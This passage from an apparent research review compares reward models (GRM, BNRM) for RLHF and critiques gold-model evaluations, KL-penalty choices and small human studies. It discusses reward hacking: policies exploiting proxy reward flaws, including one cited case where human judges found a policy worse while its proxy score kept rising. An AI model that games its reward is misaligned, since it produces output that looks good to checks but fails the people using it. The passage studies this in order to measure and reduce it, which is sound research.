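Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two of the eight benchmarks. The score on one of these, a trivia test, rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so a change in how it formats its answers may explain much of the rise. On the other policy, four of the five reward models compared with BNRM had higher recalculated averages than it did. GRM was not one of the five.

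Duan and colleagues also provide a rare human evaluation. On 50 pairs of answers, one expert preferred the BNRM-trained policy to the untuned one by 52% to 42%, and the other by 50% to 20%. GPT-4.1 preferred it by 50% to 22% on the full set of prompts. The first expert's margin is only five pairs and could easily be chance. PPO with any good reward model could also beat the untuned policy, so even a clear win would not show that BNRM is better than other reward models.

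### What the gold-model design leaves open

In the GRM experiments, the gold model supplied the training labels, scored the results and had been trained on the same collection, so a proxy that shared its bias towards, say, long answers would not be penalised for it. The gold model also shares its Mistral backbone with the 7B proxies, where GRM's lead was largest. A loss that preserves Mistral's features might help a proxy agree with another Mistral model, as well as recognise good answers. Yang and colleagues' GPT-4o comparison partly answers this objection, since GPT-4o was not used to produce the labels, but GPT-4o may also favour long, well-formatted answers.

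Removing the KL penalty favours robust reward models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with the penalty than without it, while a reward model trained to give cautious scores did better without it. Some of GRM's lead under PPO might therefore disappear if the policy trained against the ordinary model had the penalty that developers normally use.

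This objection doesn't apply to the best-of-n results, because n itself limits how far the answers can move. For PPO, the remedy is to tune the coefficient separately for each reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six values, including zero, for two of its policies, and chose 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other. GRM could still have an advantage after such tuning if it allowed a smaller penalty, which would let the policy improve further.

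The label flips in these experiments were random, unlike many real annotation errors, and existing results do not show whether this difference matters. Researchers could study systematic errors without hiring annotators by flipping the gold model's labels only where the worse answer is longer. The SFT loss would then train GRM to imitate many of those longer, worse answers, so GRM's advantage might shrink or reverse.

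The effect of model size is also unresolved. Yang and colleagues tested no proxy reward model above 7 billion parameters in these experiments, and their policy, Gemma 2B, had only 2 billion. GRM's lead grew with the larger proxy in their tests, but in Zhang and colleagues' different-source test, the policy did not clearly exploit the larger ordinary reward model either. A more capable policy might also exploit flaws that Gemma 2B could not.

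Human judges would detect errors that the proxy and the gold model share. The human evaluation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* shows that overoptimisation is not just an artefact of gold models. The judges found that a policy trained with ordinary PPO had improved after 79 steps but was much worse after 158, although its proxy score had risen throughout.

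A comparable test of GRM would train it and an ordinary reward model on the same human-labelled pairs, with the annotators' mistakes left in. Each model would then be used for PPO with its own tuned penalty. Judges who did not know which policy wrote which answer would compare the two resulting policies with each other and with the original policy. Detecting a true preference rate of 55% with 80% probability takes roughly 800 judgements, far more than the 50 pairs in the BNRM study. The judges would also need more time or expertise than the original annotators, or questions with checkable answers. Otherwise they might prefer the same long, confident, wrong answers that misled the annotators.
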